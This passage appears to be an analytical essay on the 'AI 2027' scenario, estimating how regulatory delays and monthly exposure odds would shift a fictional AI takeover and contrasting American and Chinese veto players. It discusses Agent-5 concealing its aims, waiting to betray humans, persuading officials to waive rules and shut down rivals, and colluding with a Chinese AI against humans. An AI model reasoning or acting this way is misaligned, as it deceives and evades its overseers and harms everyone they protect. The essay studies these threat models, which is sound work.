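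The construction period protects people only if they might change their minds during it. *AI 2027* leans toward the view that they won't, since each week without incident makes them trust the AI more. That is believable for satisfied users of a brilliant adviser, but it is harder to believe that the fastest industrial buildup in history, run by an AI with a great deal to hide, would go two and a half years without an accident or a leak that made powerful people reconsider.

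### Eighteen more months

If the zones take 18 months longer than in the scenario, they reach a million robots a month in mid-2030. If every later step has to wait for the robots, the takeover moves from mid-2030 to about the end of 2031. The delay might be shorter, because Consensus-1 already waits unusually long before its betrayal to be sure of winning. If six months of that wait were unnecessary, the takeover would be delayed by only a year.

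Delay would matter little to Agent-5, since *AI 2027* describes it as putting reliability far ahead of speed. Suppose each year of delay reduced what Agent-5 could achieve by one millionth. It should then accept an extra year whenever the wait lowered its risk of failure by more than one in a million. Slow procedures would therefore be unlikely to provoke it into exposing itself, because it would wait out a comment period or a Senate debate rather than do something suspicious to avoid it.

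But waiting is also risky for Agent-5, because it might be exposed. If the chance of an exposure that leads to a shutdown is *q* each month, the chance over 18 months is 1 − (1 − *q*)^18.

| Chance in each month | Chance over 18 months |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 60% |

Nobody knows the monthly chance of stopping Agent-5, and it probably falls as the story goes on. In the autumn of 2027, reporters, members of Congress and OpenBrain's own researchers are all looking for evidence, but most of them have stopped by 2029. If the monthly chance were 10% in late 2027 and 0.5% in 2030, an extra two months in 2027 would give people a 19% chance of stopping Agent-5, while an extra 18 months in 2030 would give them 9%. A short delay before officials come to depend on Agent-5 could therefore be worth more than a long one afterwards, but the steps in 2027 are the ones with no legal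 waiting period.

In 18 months, a researcher could learn to read Agent-5's thoughts with a tool that Agent-5 had not built. Americans would also elect a new House in November 2030, an election that never takes place in the original timeline. OpenBrain's American rivals start the story three to nine months behind, so one of them might build an AI good enough to show what Agent-5 was doing. That possibility gives Agent-5 a reason to hurry despite its patience, though by then Agent-5 would also have improved a great deal and might have persuaded the government to shut down OpenBrain's rivals.

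If nobody learns or does anything in that time, people live about 18 months longer and the story ends the same way.

### China has fewer people to persuade

The Chinese AI in the scenario makes the same case for weapons and zones to Beijing, where far fewer people can block a proposal. The General Secretary and the handful of leaders around him can settle most questions, and no opposition party, independent court or state government can stop them. China's legislature can suspend national laws in a chosen area. In August 2013 its standing committee authorized the government to suspend parts of several laws on foreign investment in a new free-trade zone in Shanghai, and the zone opened 30 days later. The leadership had already prepared the plan, but a comparable American zone would have needed a new act of Congress.

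Having few veto players also makes it easier to stop an AI project. When Chinese safety researchers frighten the General Secretary in November 2027, he could halt the Chinese project without asking a legislature. He wants the Americans to pause too, but their President refuses. Because the General Secretary can change China's policy alone, an AI that wants to prevent a halt would need to reassure only him.

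China also needs time to produce turbines, gears and concrete, but it starts with a larger manufacturing industry than America's and already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. If procedures delayed only the American zones, China would pull ahead. *AI 2027* estimates that an independent robot economy would double in about a year. At that rate, an 18-month head start would make China's robot economy about 2.8 times as large as America's. Agent-5 would regularly cite that figure to American officials as a strong argument for waiving the rules that still caused delays.

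The lead could also change who benefits from the delay. The two AIs agree in early 2028 to support each other against humans, so robots built in China could serve both. A slow Congress would then postpone the takeover only if Consensus-1 also needed American robots, or if Americans still controlled enough weapons to make it wait.
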